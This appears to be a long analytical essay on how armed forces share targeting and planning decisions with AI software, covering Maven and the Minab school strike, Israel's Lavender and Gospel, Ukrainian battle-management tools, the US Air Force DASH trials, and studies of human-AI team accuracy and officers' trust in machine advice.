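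Accounts differ on what Anthropic's Claude did inside Maven. Claude is a large language model, a program that reads and writes text. Klare reports that Palantir's system had included Claude since late 2024, and that commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, it could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The Decoder, a trade publication, cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarising relevant documents, and adds that language models were not yet capable of making targeting decisions.

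These descriptions may overlap, because a summary can determine which sites an analyst considers, but suggesting 1,000 targets would be a much larger handover than summarising documents about them. The similar totals of 1,000 suggestions and 1,000 strikes don't prove that officers simply accepted the list. Proving that would require matching the suggested targets with the ones struck, and knowing which were already on Central Command's lists. By May 2026, according to Klare, the US military could no longer use Anthropic's services because the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon turned to OpenAI and other companies to replace Anthropic.

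Supporters of Maven say it makes strikes more accurate and less harmful to civilians. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence of either benefit. A rise in deaths would not by itself show that the software was responsible, because the number of strikes or the type of fighting could also have changed.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon began a full investigation in March but had not released its report by mid-October, when The Straits Times reported that officials planned to delay it further (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The public knows the findings only from officials who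 spoke anonymously. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

The error started in the intelligence records. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the military site, and satellite images from 2018 showed a football pitch and children's play markings. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that a US analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database for developing targets. Staff reviewed the building again in later years but did not correct the database. People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times (2026) that the coding Central Command received from the Defense Intelligence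 Agency labelled the school a military target.

The military then missed several chances to catch the mistake. The Trump administration's order for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise targets. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, Maven cut much of the work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes, including checks that each target suited the operation's aims. Nobody from the military's civilian-harm teams, which map where civilians live and work and suggest less dangerous ways to attack, reviewed the site. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reports that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one.

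The reported finding about AI is that some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag old or contradictory intelligence, which it did not do. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding flaws in it, and that nothing pointed to a failure of its software. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, people familiar with the contracts told Bloomberg that the government was responsible for the quality of the data, and that users can come to expect more from a system than its contract promises.

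If the officials are right, the staff had in effect relied on Maven for a check that no commander had delegated to it, so no one had tested whether Maven could do it. In the Patriot case, by contrast, the army had deliberately given classification to the software and could later tighten the criteria.

Earlier accounts blamed people more firmly. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti reached the same conclusion from interviews with former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. Central Command had probably taken the compound from a target list that the US had built over decades, and human reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike. He argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer comparison of satellite images or an internet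 search could have revealed the school. That is plausible, but there is no public evidence that anyone asked for such a check.

Klare's article is harder to reconcile with this. It calls AI's role in the strike unclear, yet it also describes a preliminary military assessment that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Still, the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently chose the school or that Maven malfunctioned. The officials' accounts support only the narrower conclusion that excessive reliance on Maven was one of several failures, and outsiders cannot judge its relative importance without the full report.

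A UN-backed fact-finding mission also examined the strike and found reasonable grounds to believe that it was a war crime, but this finding does not settle what the software contributed. Future US reports may leave the same question open. According to Military Times coverage of a congressional hearing, the Pentagon must report on civilian casualties each year but has no specific duty to identify whether AI contributed.

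After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. Some staff had wrongly assumed that the software already did this checking. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the new functions had already found some anomalies. Central Command has also tightened its procedures and uses AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

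### Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli army has used two systems in Gaza that recommend targets. Gospel proposes buildings and other structures. Lavender rates how likely each person is to belong to an armed group.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that, according to six Israeli intelligence officers, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The army knew from checking a sample that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, some 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake.

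The army rejected this account. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and that analysts had to verify independently that each target met the legal and military conditions. Defenders of its procedures add that legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers revise the suggested targets together, and that only a commander can decide to use force.

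Like the army, Kahn and colleagues dispute the first reports that operators had only seconds to decide, which they think were probably incorrect. But they hold commanders responsible, because they think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept under Israel's rules of engagement. They make this argument in a footnote and rely on later newspaper reporting, so it is no better documented than the claim it disputes.

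The confidence level a commander chooses can greatly change whom the software marks. Suppose it rates a large number of men from 0 to 100. With a cut-off of 90, it marks 100 men, of whom 95 are militants. With a cut-off of 70, it marks 300, of whom 225 are militants. By lowering the cut-off, the commander has added 130 militants and 70 other men to the list without changing the program. Abraham's sources said the army also decided how many civilian deaths to accept, which in the first weeks of the war was 15 or 20 for each low-ranking militant. At the hearing that Military Times covered, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that if commanders decide beforehand how much civilian harm is acceptable, the machine works within a framework that people have set.

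The argument about thresholds is consistent with the report that checks took seconds, because a commander can choose a low cut-off and his officers can also check the names too quickly. The cut-off matters more when the checks are brief, because officers catch fewer of its errors before a strike. Both sides agree that Lavender helped to find and sort the names and that a person formally approved each attack. They mainly dispute how carefully those people checked the names, which outsiders cannot determine without the army's records.

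### Ukraine

Ukraine's battle-management software mainly helps people share what they see and act on it sooner. Kahn and colleagues name three systems, Delta, GIS Arta and Kropyva, that consolidate battlefield sensor data, make it searchable and offer recommendations. Delta gives units a common map of friendly and enemy forces. GIS Arta matches a reported target with weapons that can reach it, and Kropyva puts maps and artillery calculations on a tablet. Soldiers and drone crews still report many targets, and commanders decide whether to fire. The software has taken over much of the work between those steps, such as passing on coordinates and working out which gun is in range.

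Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the congressional hearing that AI in Ukraine had cut the time needed for decisions from hours to minutes. If so, commanders have less time to reconsider, even where they still approve every decision. But some of the time saved probably came from better communications, since a digital map saves time even without AI.

Ukrainian drone makers have practical reasons for leaving the final decision to a person. A representative of one company, Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting would catch fewer than half of the targets because they are all camouflaged. The companies also consider the risk of hitting the wrong thing too high. These are firms describing their own products, so their accounts may not hold for every unit at the front. Their restraint also seems to depend partly on how well the software performs, and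 they might hand over more if it could detect camouflaged targets.

### Staff work

Much of what reaches a commander is text that generative AI can write, including intelligence summaries, draft orders and comparisons of plans. The Pentagon gives its personnel access to commercial models through a portal called GenAI.mil, and posters in the building urge people to use it. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, reports that the portal reached 1.5 million users in six months. Siegel, writing for the trade site Warrior Maven, reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said AI use had grown by about 1,420,000 users in a year, or 1,775 per cent, which implies a rise from roughly 80,000 users to 1.5 million.

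These numbers measure access to the software, not how much authority commanders have delegated to it. A clerk who uses it to tidy up a leave request counts as one user, and so does a planner who has it write the three options that a general will choose between. The planner's use may affect a battle, but the total doesn't distinguish it from the clerk's. It would be more useful to measure how often commanders receive options that software wrote, and whether they can tell which ones those are.

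Senior headquarters encourage staff to use AI. According to Siegel, every update for General Ronald Clark, the commander of US Army Pacific, opens with a "data minute", in which staff discuss ways to use generative AI or AI agents (programs that carry out several steps towards a goal by themselves). The Army presents this as help with day-to-day tasks and insists that human judgement comes first. The US Air Force has also tested software that proposes courses of action, but these tests of what it can draft don't show which decisions commanders leave to it.

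Nichols would go much further and put AI agents under commanders as subordinates, with a mission and limits. He already runs dozens of agents in his basement, which he acknowledges is a hobby. They look for underpriced computer hardware according to his intent, even when he is unreachable. They show how easily one person can now delegate a continuous task to software, but their worst possible mistake is a bad hardware purchase.

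The table lists what the systems above have taken over at each step. "Kept" refers only to formal authority.

| Step | Status | Who does what | How well known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaging missiles in air defence | Handed over within limits | People set the criteria and the mode; software classifies and can fire | Well, from official inquiries |
| Finding and sorting possible targets | Shared | Software searches images, signals and databases; analysts review what it finds | Fairly well in outline, poorly for particular strikes |
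| Checking that intelligence is current | Shared, at first without anyone deciding so | Analysts maintain the records; some US staff relied on Maven to notice errors, and it now has tools for this | From unnamed officials |
| Ranking targets | Shared | Software ranks by chosen criteria; officers select | Officials confirm Maven's role, but reports differ on Claude's |
| Choosing a unit and weapon | Shared | Software proposes a match; officers accept or change it | From officials and developers |
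| Setting confidence levels and acceptable civilian harm | Kept | Commanders decide, often before any target appears | Disputed in Israel's case |
| Approving a strike | Kept | A person approves; the time and care taken vary | Formal rules are public, actual practice mostly is not |
| Assessing damage | Shared | Software can review reports and suggest new targets; people decide whether to strike again | Poorly, from general descriptions |
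| Drafting plans and summaries | Shared | Software drafts; staff edit and commanders choose | User numbers only |

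## Do human-machine teams decide better than people or machines alone?

A headquarters that lets software rank its targets or draft its plans will usually decide faster, but it may not decide better. To find out, researchers must give the same problems to people alone, to software alone and to both together, then compare the decisions. The US Air Force did part of this in 2025, in three trials in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each trial, companies and Air Force programmers built tools for one part of the work of battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. Civilian researchers have made the full comparison many times, on tasks such as sorting images or spotting fake reviews.

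### The DASH trials

DASH 1 took place in April 2025. Its tools worked out which battlefield actions, such as striking an enemy or resupplying a friendly unit, were "possible, permissible, and desirable". *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports the Air Force's initial analysis, in which the software cut the team's average decision time to a seventh. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people did alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with a similar level of error.

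According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, a mixed American and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI, then a similar one with it. Practice may therefore explain part of the team's sevenfold gain in speed. The Air Force gave an error figure for the machine's answers but not for the decisions that people and software reached together. Battle managers could have caught some of the machine's errors or added others of their own.

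In DASH 2, held that July, the tools chose the best available weapon for a target that someone had already identified. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported that the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams, and were about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. In one case, 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90 per cent.

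Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team behind the trials, was more cautious when he spoke to reporters in September. The software had produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people had produced three in about 16 minutes, but he said the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". He gave the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) notes that subtle errors like this are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct.

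The general's figures imply that the software was about 400 times faster per plan, but the trial's director, Colonel John Ohlund, told DefenseScoop that it was 16 times faster. They were presumably measuring different things. Someone still has to check the output. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. If 70 per cent were valid, 90 of those 300 would fail, and a person who spent 30 seconds on each solution would need two and a half hours to check all 300. Checking only the solutions the software ranked highest would be faster, but it would mean relying on the software's ranking.

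Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, suggested keeping the uses of AI narrow at first. He argued in *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) that operators can second-guess a system when they have a good intuition for what its results should be. Such intuition would help with a single weapon and target, but much less with thousands of combinations.

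### The 97 per cent result

The task in DASH 3, held in September 2025, was to produce whole courses of action, such as a plan for an airstrike or for moving aircraft whose base had been damaged. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, and that the software could produce plans in under a minute. People typically took around 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their options were viable.

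The Air Force ran the trial, judged the plans and announced the result. It did not publish its criteria for viability with the figures, or say whether the evaluators knew which plans came from software. It also compared the best of several tools with people in general. The winner of any contest does well partly because of luck and the particular problems set, so although a buyer would want the best tool, it should be tested on new problems before anyone relies on the 97 per cent.

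Ohlund listed further limits in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had deliberately put people under stress and given them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data, but the people forgot some of it. The company with the winning tool had put all the data into a consistent form and translated the written guidance for its software, so human work also contributed to the software's score.

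The result still has some value, because war also brings stress and unfamiliar problems, and software that stores every missile's range would help an overloaded staff. But the trial gives little evidence of how the tools would compare with experienced planners using systems they know. It also doesn't show that the developers had fixed the weakness DASH 2 exposed. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

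The two percentages also measure the share of plans that were viable, but a commander needs only one viable plan. Suppose a staff writes three plans, as people did in DASH 2, and each has an independent 48 per cent chance of being viable. The chance that at least one is viable is then 1 − 0.52³, or 86 per cent. The true figure would probably be lower, because plans by the same staff tend to share mistakes, and the commander must still recognise a viable one. Even so, the gap between people and machine could be much smaller for the final decision than for the average plan.

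Most importantly, the comparison of 97 with 48 per cent is between a machine and people, and does not include human-machine teams. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, described some of the software's outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her something to build on. A team working this way could plausibly do better than either partner alone, but the Air Force gave no score for the plans that operators completed from the software's outputs.

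Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If software did all 13 steps, got each right 97 per cent of the time and corrected no errors, only 67 per cent of the plans would be sound.

The Air Force began to connect the steps in May 2026. In an experiment called MASH, software identified things on the battlefield, matched them with weapons or other capabilities, and generated courses of action. An air battle manager said his team used to need 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could now complete five or six in that time. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), data analysis was still under way, though Ohlund said the early trends resembled those of previous trials. A later DASH event put a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed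 crew. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes data on the crew's workload but gives no accuracy figures.

### What civilian experiments found

The best-known evidence on human-AI teams is a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

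The combination did beat people alone, by 0.64. A trial like DASH 1, which compares a staff with and without software, can therefore show a large improvement even if the software would have done better by itself. That advantage may be somewhat inflated, because Vaccaro and her co-authors found signs that researchers are more likely to publish such successes.

The results depended on the task. When participants had to choose from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better partner alone by 0.27. When they had to create something, such as a text or an image, it did better by 0.19. Only 34 of the results came from creative tasks, too few to rule out that the gain was due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Approving or refusing a strike is a choice between fixed options, while drafting a course of action is closer to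 creating something. This gives some reason to expect more from software that helps a staff write plans than from software that gives yes-or-no answers for an officer to check.

Which partner was better alone mattered even more. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI outperformed people. Both patterns appeared in one experiment, which used the same set-up for two tasks and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time in each. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was still less than the AI scored by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the machine. In more than 95 per cent of the systems they reviewed,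 a person made the final decision, which is also what armed forces promise for strikes.

Most of this evidence predates today's generative AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and her co-authors found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. That result might have raised hopes that the loss was disappearing as the software improved.

Newer evidence doesn't support that hope. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which had been in their earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35, or by 0.20 when they excluded outliers. The combination did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. Explanations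 from the AI had made no significant difference in the older studies, but in the newer ones they were associated with a greater improvement over people alone.

For this second review, AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. They also warn that the findings about explanations and divided tasks are exploratory, since experiments that used them may have differed in other ways. Neither review was about commanders. The participants included crowdworkers, students and doctors, and both reviews put very different measures of performance on a single scale. The reviews show that a person and a good machine don't automatically make a better team, but they can't be used to predict how much a headquarters' own team would gain or lose.

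### Command staffs in wargames

Wargames come closer to a commander's problems, although they rarely allow such careful measurement. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. In one, officers on a course for theatre army staffs used Donovan, a Scale AI system running the language model GPT-4o, in a game about US Army Pacific. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using it because of earlier experiments. As soon as the organisers allowed it, the players asked Donovan for a solution.

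The software's plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team realised this after half an hour of play, but one member still deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf report that this delayed the necessary changes and nearly made the team lose the game. They call this anchoring, in which an early answer pulls later thinking towards it. A flawed first draft from a respected colonel might have anchored the team too, and a single game can't show which is worse.

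In the other exercise, army strategists in training had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. They ended with a much less aggressive policy than the software had first recommended, so its advice anchored them less. However, both the students and the software left out Taiwan, which the scenario did not mention. A facilitator noticed because he had seen students do the same ever since Taiwan had become less prominent in the news.

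Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason about situations without precedent, however users prompt it. The exercise doesn't show this, because Taiwan is an obvious subject in any discussion of conflict with China, and the students missed it too. The exercise supports only the narrower claim that software may not catch what a group has overlooked when nobody asks it to look. Wilcox and Metcalf describe the evidence as anecdotal, and a newer model might have raised Taiwan. Still, the case is a useful warning for anyone who counts on a second opinion, because a human and a machine can catch each other's mistakes only where those mistakes differ.

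### Prediction and judgement

A common way to divide work between humans and machines is to separate prediction from judgement. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) define prediction as filling in missing information from available data, which includes recognising objects as well as forecasting events. Judgement means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. A decision also needs data at the start and an action at the end.

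Take the vehicle at the road junction again, with its 85 per cent score. Suppose the commander values the destruction of a tank at 1 and counts a strike on anything else as a loss of *L*. On average, a strike is then worth

*0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × L*

If she thinks a mistake is three times as bad as a success is good, this comes to 0.40, which favours the strike. If she thinks it is ten times as bad, this comes to −0.65, and she should hold fire. The prediction is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from her judgement. The law may also forbid a strike that the calculation favours.

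Goldfarb and Lindsay expect cheaper prediction to make judgement more valuable, much as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. They divide military tasks according to how much good data there is and how easily people can define what they want:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clearly defined goals** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a weapon picks the wrong target |
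| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

When people can specify the judgement in advance, one decision by a senior commander can apply to thousands of cases. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to concentrate authority at the top. When the right choice depends on local details, each prediction needs a new judgement, often from someone junior. Goldfarb and Lindsay think most military operations are of the second kind, because the data are poor and the goals are contested.

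The main objection is that current systems now do more than predict. The tools in DASH 1 had to determine which actions were permissible and desirable, as well as which were possible. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that two companies' tools in DASH 2 ranked every recommendation by the situation and the commander's intent. To do that, software has to turn an instruction such as "protect the port but save fuel" into a trade-off between ships and fuel. The commander wrote the instruction, but she may never have considered that trade-off. A language model could even learn from her past decisions to predict what she would prefer, which would make judgement itself a prediction task.

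Goldfarb and Lindsay's partial answer is that machines don't understand why a prediction matters or when it stops mattering. A model of the commander's past preferences would therefore be least useful when a change in the war had given her reason to revise them. This supports their view that someone must keep setting the goals, but it doesn't restore a clean division of labour between people and machines. A planner who sees one score beside each option can't tell how much of it is an estimate of the facts and how much is a view of what is worth having. She would need to see the two separately to judge either.

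### When a human check helps

Simple arithmetic shows why a human check can improve one machine and make another worse. Suppose software answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether an aircraft is hostile, and a person can reverse the answer. The software is right with probability *p*. The person catches a share *d* of its errors but also wrongly overrides a share *f* of its correct answers. Since there are only two possible answers, reversing a wrong one always gives the right one. The team's accuracy is

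*p(1 − f) + (1 − p)d*

Here *p(1 − f)* is the share of cases in which the person accepts a correct answer from the software, and *(1 − p)d* is the share in which she corrects an error. Suppose she catches half of the software's errors and wrongly overrides 5 per cent of its correct answers. If the software is right 70 per cent of the time, the team is right in 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 81.5 per cent, of cases. If the software is right 95 per cent of the time, the team is right in 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 92.75 per cent, of cases, which is worse than the software alone.

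She is just as skilled in both cases, but the better software leaves her fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to override by mistake. In 1,000 decisions, the 95 per cent machine makes 50 errors. She corrects 25 of them and introduces 47 or 48 new ones. In general, her checks raise accuracy only if *p* is below *d/(d + f)*, which here is about 91 per cent. She would improve on the 95 per cent machine only if the share of its errors she caught were more than 19 times the share of its correct answers she overrode.

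The same reasoning applies to the experiment with birds and hotel reviews, where the AI was right 73 per cent of the time. People working with it were right 90 per cent of the time with birds, so they must have corrected at least 63 per cent of its errors. They were right only 69 per cent of the time with hotel reviews, so they must have overridden at least 5 per cent of its correct answers. This fits the explanation that people who know a task well are better at deciding when to overrule the AI.

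A team can also do worse than the person would have done alone. Maven's reported accuracy is 60 per cent, against 84 per cent for human analysts. If an analyst using Maven corrected only half of its errors and overrode 5 per cent of its correct answers, the pair would score 77 per cent. At the same override rate, she would have to correct more than two-thirds of Maven's errors to do as well as she would working alone.

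Checking only some of the answers often helps. Suppose four-fifths of cases are easy, and the 95 per cent machine is right in 99 per cent of those and 79 per cent of the hard ones. If the same person reviews only the hard cases, overall accuracy rises to about 96.3 per cent, but if she reviews everything, it falls to 92.75 per cent. Selective checking works only if someone can tell in advance which cases are hard.

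The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but in war they seldom are. Suppose every error by the machine that is 95 per cent accurate is a strike on the wrong target, and every mistaken override is a missed chance to hit the right one. In 1,000 decisions, the person prevents 25 wrongful strikes but causes 47 or 48 missed chances. If a wrongful strike is more than about twice as bad as a missed chance, she improves the results even though she lowers accuracy. Vaccaro and her co-authors made a similar point in 2024 about radiology and bail decisions, where people may be worth keeping in the process if they prevent rare but very serious errors. In missile defence the opposite could be true, since one mistaken override might lose the ship.

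The formula also treats *d* and *f* as fixed, but they depend on how much time the person has and how much she trusts the software. Experiments on officers' reliance on machine advice test some of these effects.

An enemy can deliberately lower the team's accuracy. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect adversaries to corrupt the data that AI systems learn from, or to change the problem once a machine has become good at solving it. A machine that scores 95 per cent in tests might fall to 60 per cent against decoys. If the person in the example still caught half of the errors, she would raise accuracy to 77 per cent. But if she saw only what the machine saw, the decoys might fool her too. If she caught just one error in ten, the team would score 61 per cent, hardly better than the machine alone.

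The evidence for the common claim that people are most valuable in unfamiliar situations, where software has no relevant experience, is weaker than one might expect. According to *Confirmation bias*, a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues found that human-AI teams did no better than the AI alone on three difficult tasks, with cases unlike those the AI had learned from. In DASH 3, people did much worse on unfamiliar problems, while the best software coped because its developers had prepared the relevant data beforehand. Developers could not do that for an unforeseen event in war, and the DASH trials did not test how people and software would compare in that situation.

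## Do officers trust machine advice, and do they act on it?

Researchers have looked in officers, soldiers and cadets for automation bias, which would make them catch too few of a machine's errors, and algorithm aversion, which would make them override too many of its correct answers. Some researchers ask people how much they would trust a system, while others give them advice and record whether they follow it. The two methods can give different results. An officer who says she distrusts software might still accept its list of targets because she has no time to draw up her own, and one who praises AI in general might ignore it whenever it contradicts her.

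### What officers say

The most detailed evidence on senior officers' stated trust comes from Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, reports a conjoint experiment, in which people rate descriptions whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can work out how much each feature matters. In October 2023 he surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, where the armed forces train many of their future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new military technology that uses AI, and rated it from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The descriptions varied nine attributes:

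| Attribute | What varied | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Ground, air or space | About 0.65 for each |
| Purpose | Strikes, protection, intelligence collection or relaying communications | 0.68 for intelligence, 0.66 for protection, lower for strikes |
| Precision | Moderate, substantial or maximum | 0.59, 0.62 and 0.70 |
| Autonomy | Manual, mixed or full | 0.68 for mixed, 0.59 for full |
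| Civilian deaths | From 0–2 upwards | 0.47 for the highest number |
| Soldiers saved | From 0–2 upwards | 0.58 for the lowest number |
| Contribution to the mission | Low, medium or high | 0.67 for high |
| Regulation | None, US or international | 0.66 for US, 0.67 for international |
| Other users | China, Russia, Turkey, France, Israel or Saudi Arabia | About 0.65 for each |

On the original five-point scale, 0.70 corresponds to 3.8 and 0.59 to about 3.4, so the officers leaned towards trust even when the technology was only moderately precise. The only average in the table below the neutral midpoint is the one for the highest number of civilian deaths. Moving from the fewest civilian deaths to the most lowered trust by 0.31, while moving from moderate to maximum precision raised it by only 0.11. One officer would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many US soldiers.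 Another wanted accuracy above 95 per cent from any strike system that had no human to hold accountable. The officers trusted a mixture of human and machine control more than full autonomy or manual operation.

Lushenko's survey asked officers to imagine the US Army using a new technology with AI in a large war against an enemy of similar strength. The platforms, missions and casualty figures suggest a drone or another weapon more than an adviser. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about trust in AI for strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis, but in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point he described the same survey as a study of partnership with machines on the battlefield. He argues that senior officers probably weigh similar considerations at every level of war, and suggests that scholars who disagree repeat the survey with explicitly strategic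 scenarios. Until someone does, the results are weak evidence about how a general would treat software that recommended a blockade.

Each description also included the number of civilians killed and soldiers saved, which a commander wouldn't know when deciding whether to rely on a system. The ratings therefore show which results officers think would justify trust, but not whether officers can recognise in advance a system that will produce those results.

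Lushenko received nearly 100 usable responses, containing more than 800 ratings. He calls this a convenience sample, meaning he chose people because he could reach them, and says it does not represent the US military as a whole. In November 2023 he extended the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly ones that contributed most to the mission. We can't tell from one survey of each group whether the cadets will become more cautious with experience or keep this tolerance of error as they rise in rank.

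Senior British officers seem to think in similar terms. Lushenko cites a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues of officers at Britain's Joint Services Command and Staff College. He reports that the officers' views on AI in tactical, operational and strategic decisions also depended on a defined set of factors, largely the same ones he tested.

Officers may approve systems they distrust. Lushenko notes that senior officers may have to adopt AI if politicians and superiors insist on it. One of his respondents wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but added that this had to be weighed against AI's large future role. The survey measured trust but not whether officers would field the technology, so it can't show how many would approve a system they distrust.

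### Changing an answer

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how 9,000 adults responded to advice, with about 1,000 participants in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most of these rounds, an adviser presented as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their first answer. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in training. Whether the advice was right was determined at random.

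People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice, most often when the adviser was a well-trained human analyst. But when the adviser was still in training, they followed the algorithm more often than the human, so they had no general aversion to machines. People who had failed every practice round changed their answers on the AI's advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who had got every practice round right.

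Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and practical experience. They estimated that people with the least background changed their answers in response to AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to a peak of 25 per cent as background increased, then fell to 16 per cent among people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The estimates for people with the most background are uncertain because they depend on few people, and only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

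The curve shows who is most open to influence from a machine. It does not by itself show who relies on one too much, because a person who changes a wrong answer to the AI's right one has used the advice well.

Horowitz and Kahn thought the public was a fair stand-in for the military because they saw no reason to expect civilians to differ from the junior personnel who would normally do this kind of identification. They later tested this with Laura Resnick Samotin of West Point. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier sample who had attended university and were no older than 25. The cadets changed their answers in 14 per cent of rounds with advice, compared with 23 per cent for the civilians. Another part of the paper gives lower rates, 6.5 and 11.6 per cent, without explaining the discrepancy, but the cadets'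 rate is a little over half of the civilians' in both cases.

The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. The advice was right only about half the time, however well tested the adviser supposedly was. Since there were only two possible answers, a cadet who disagreed with the adviser would be right about 77 per cent of the time. A civilian would be right only about 52 per cent of the time, so she would lose little by giving way. The cadets' skill could therefore explain much of their restraint, without any special understanding of AI.

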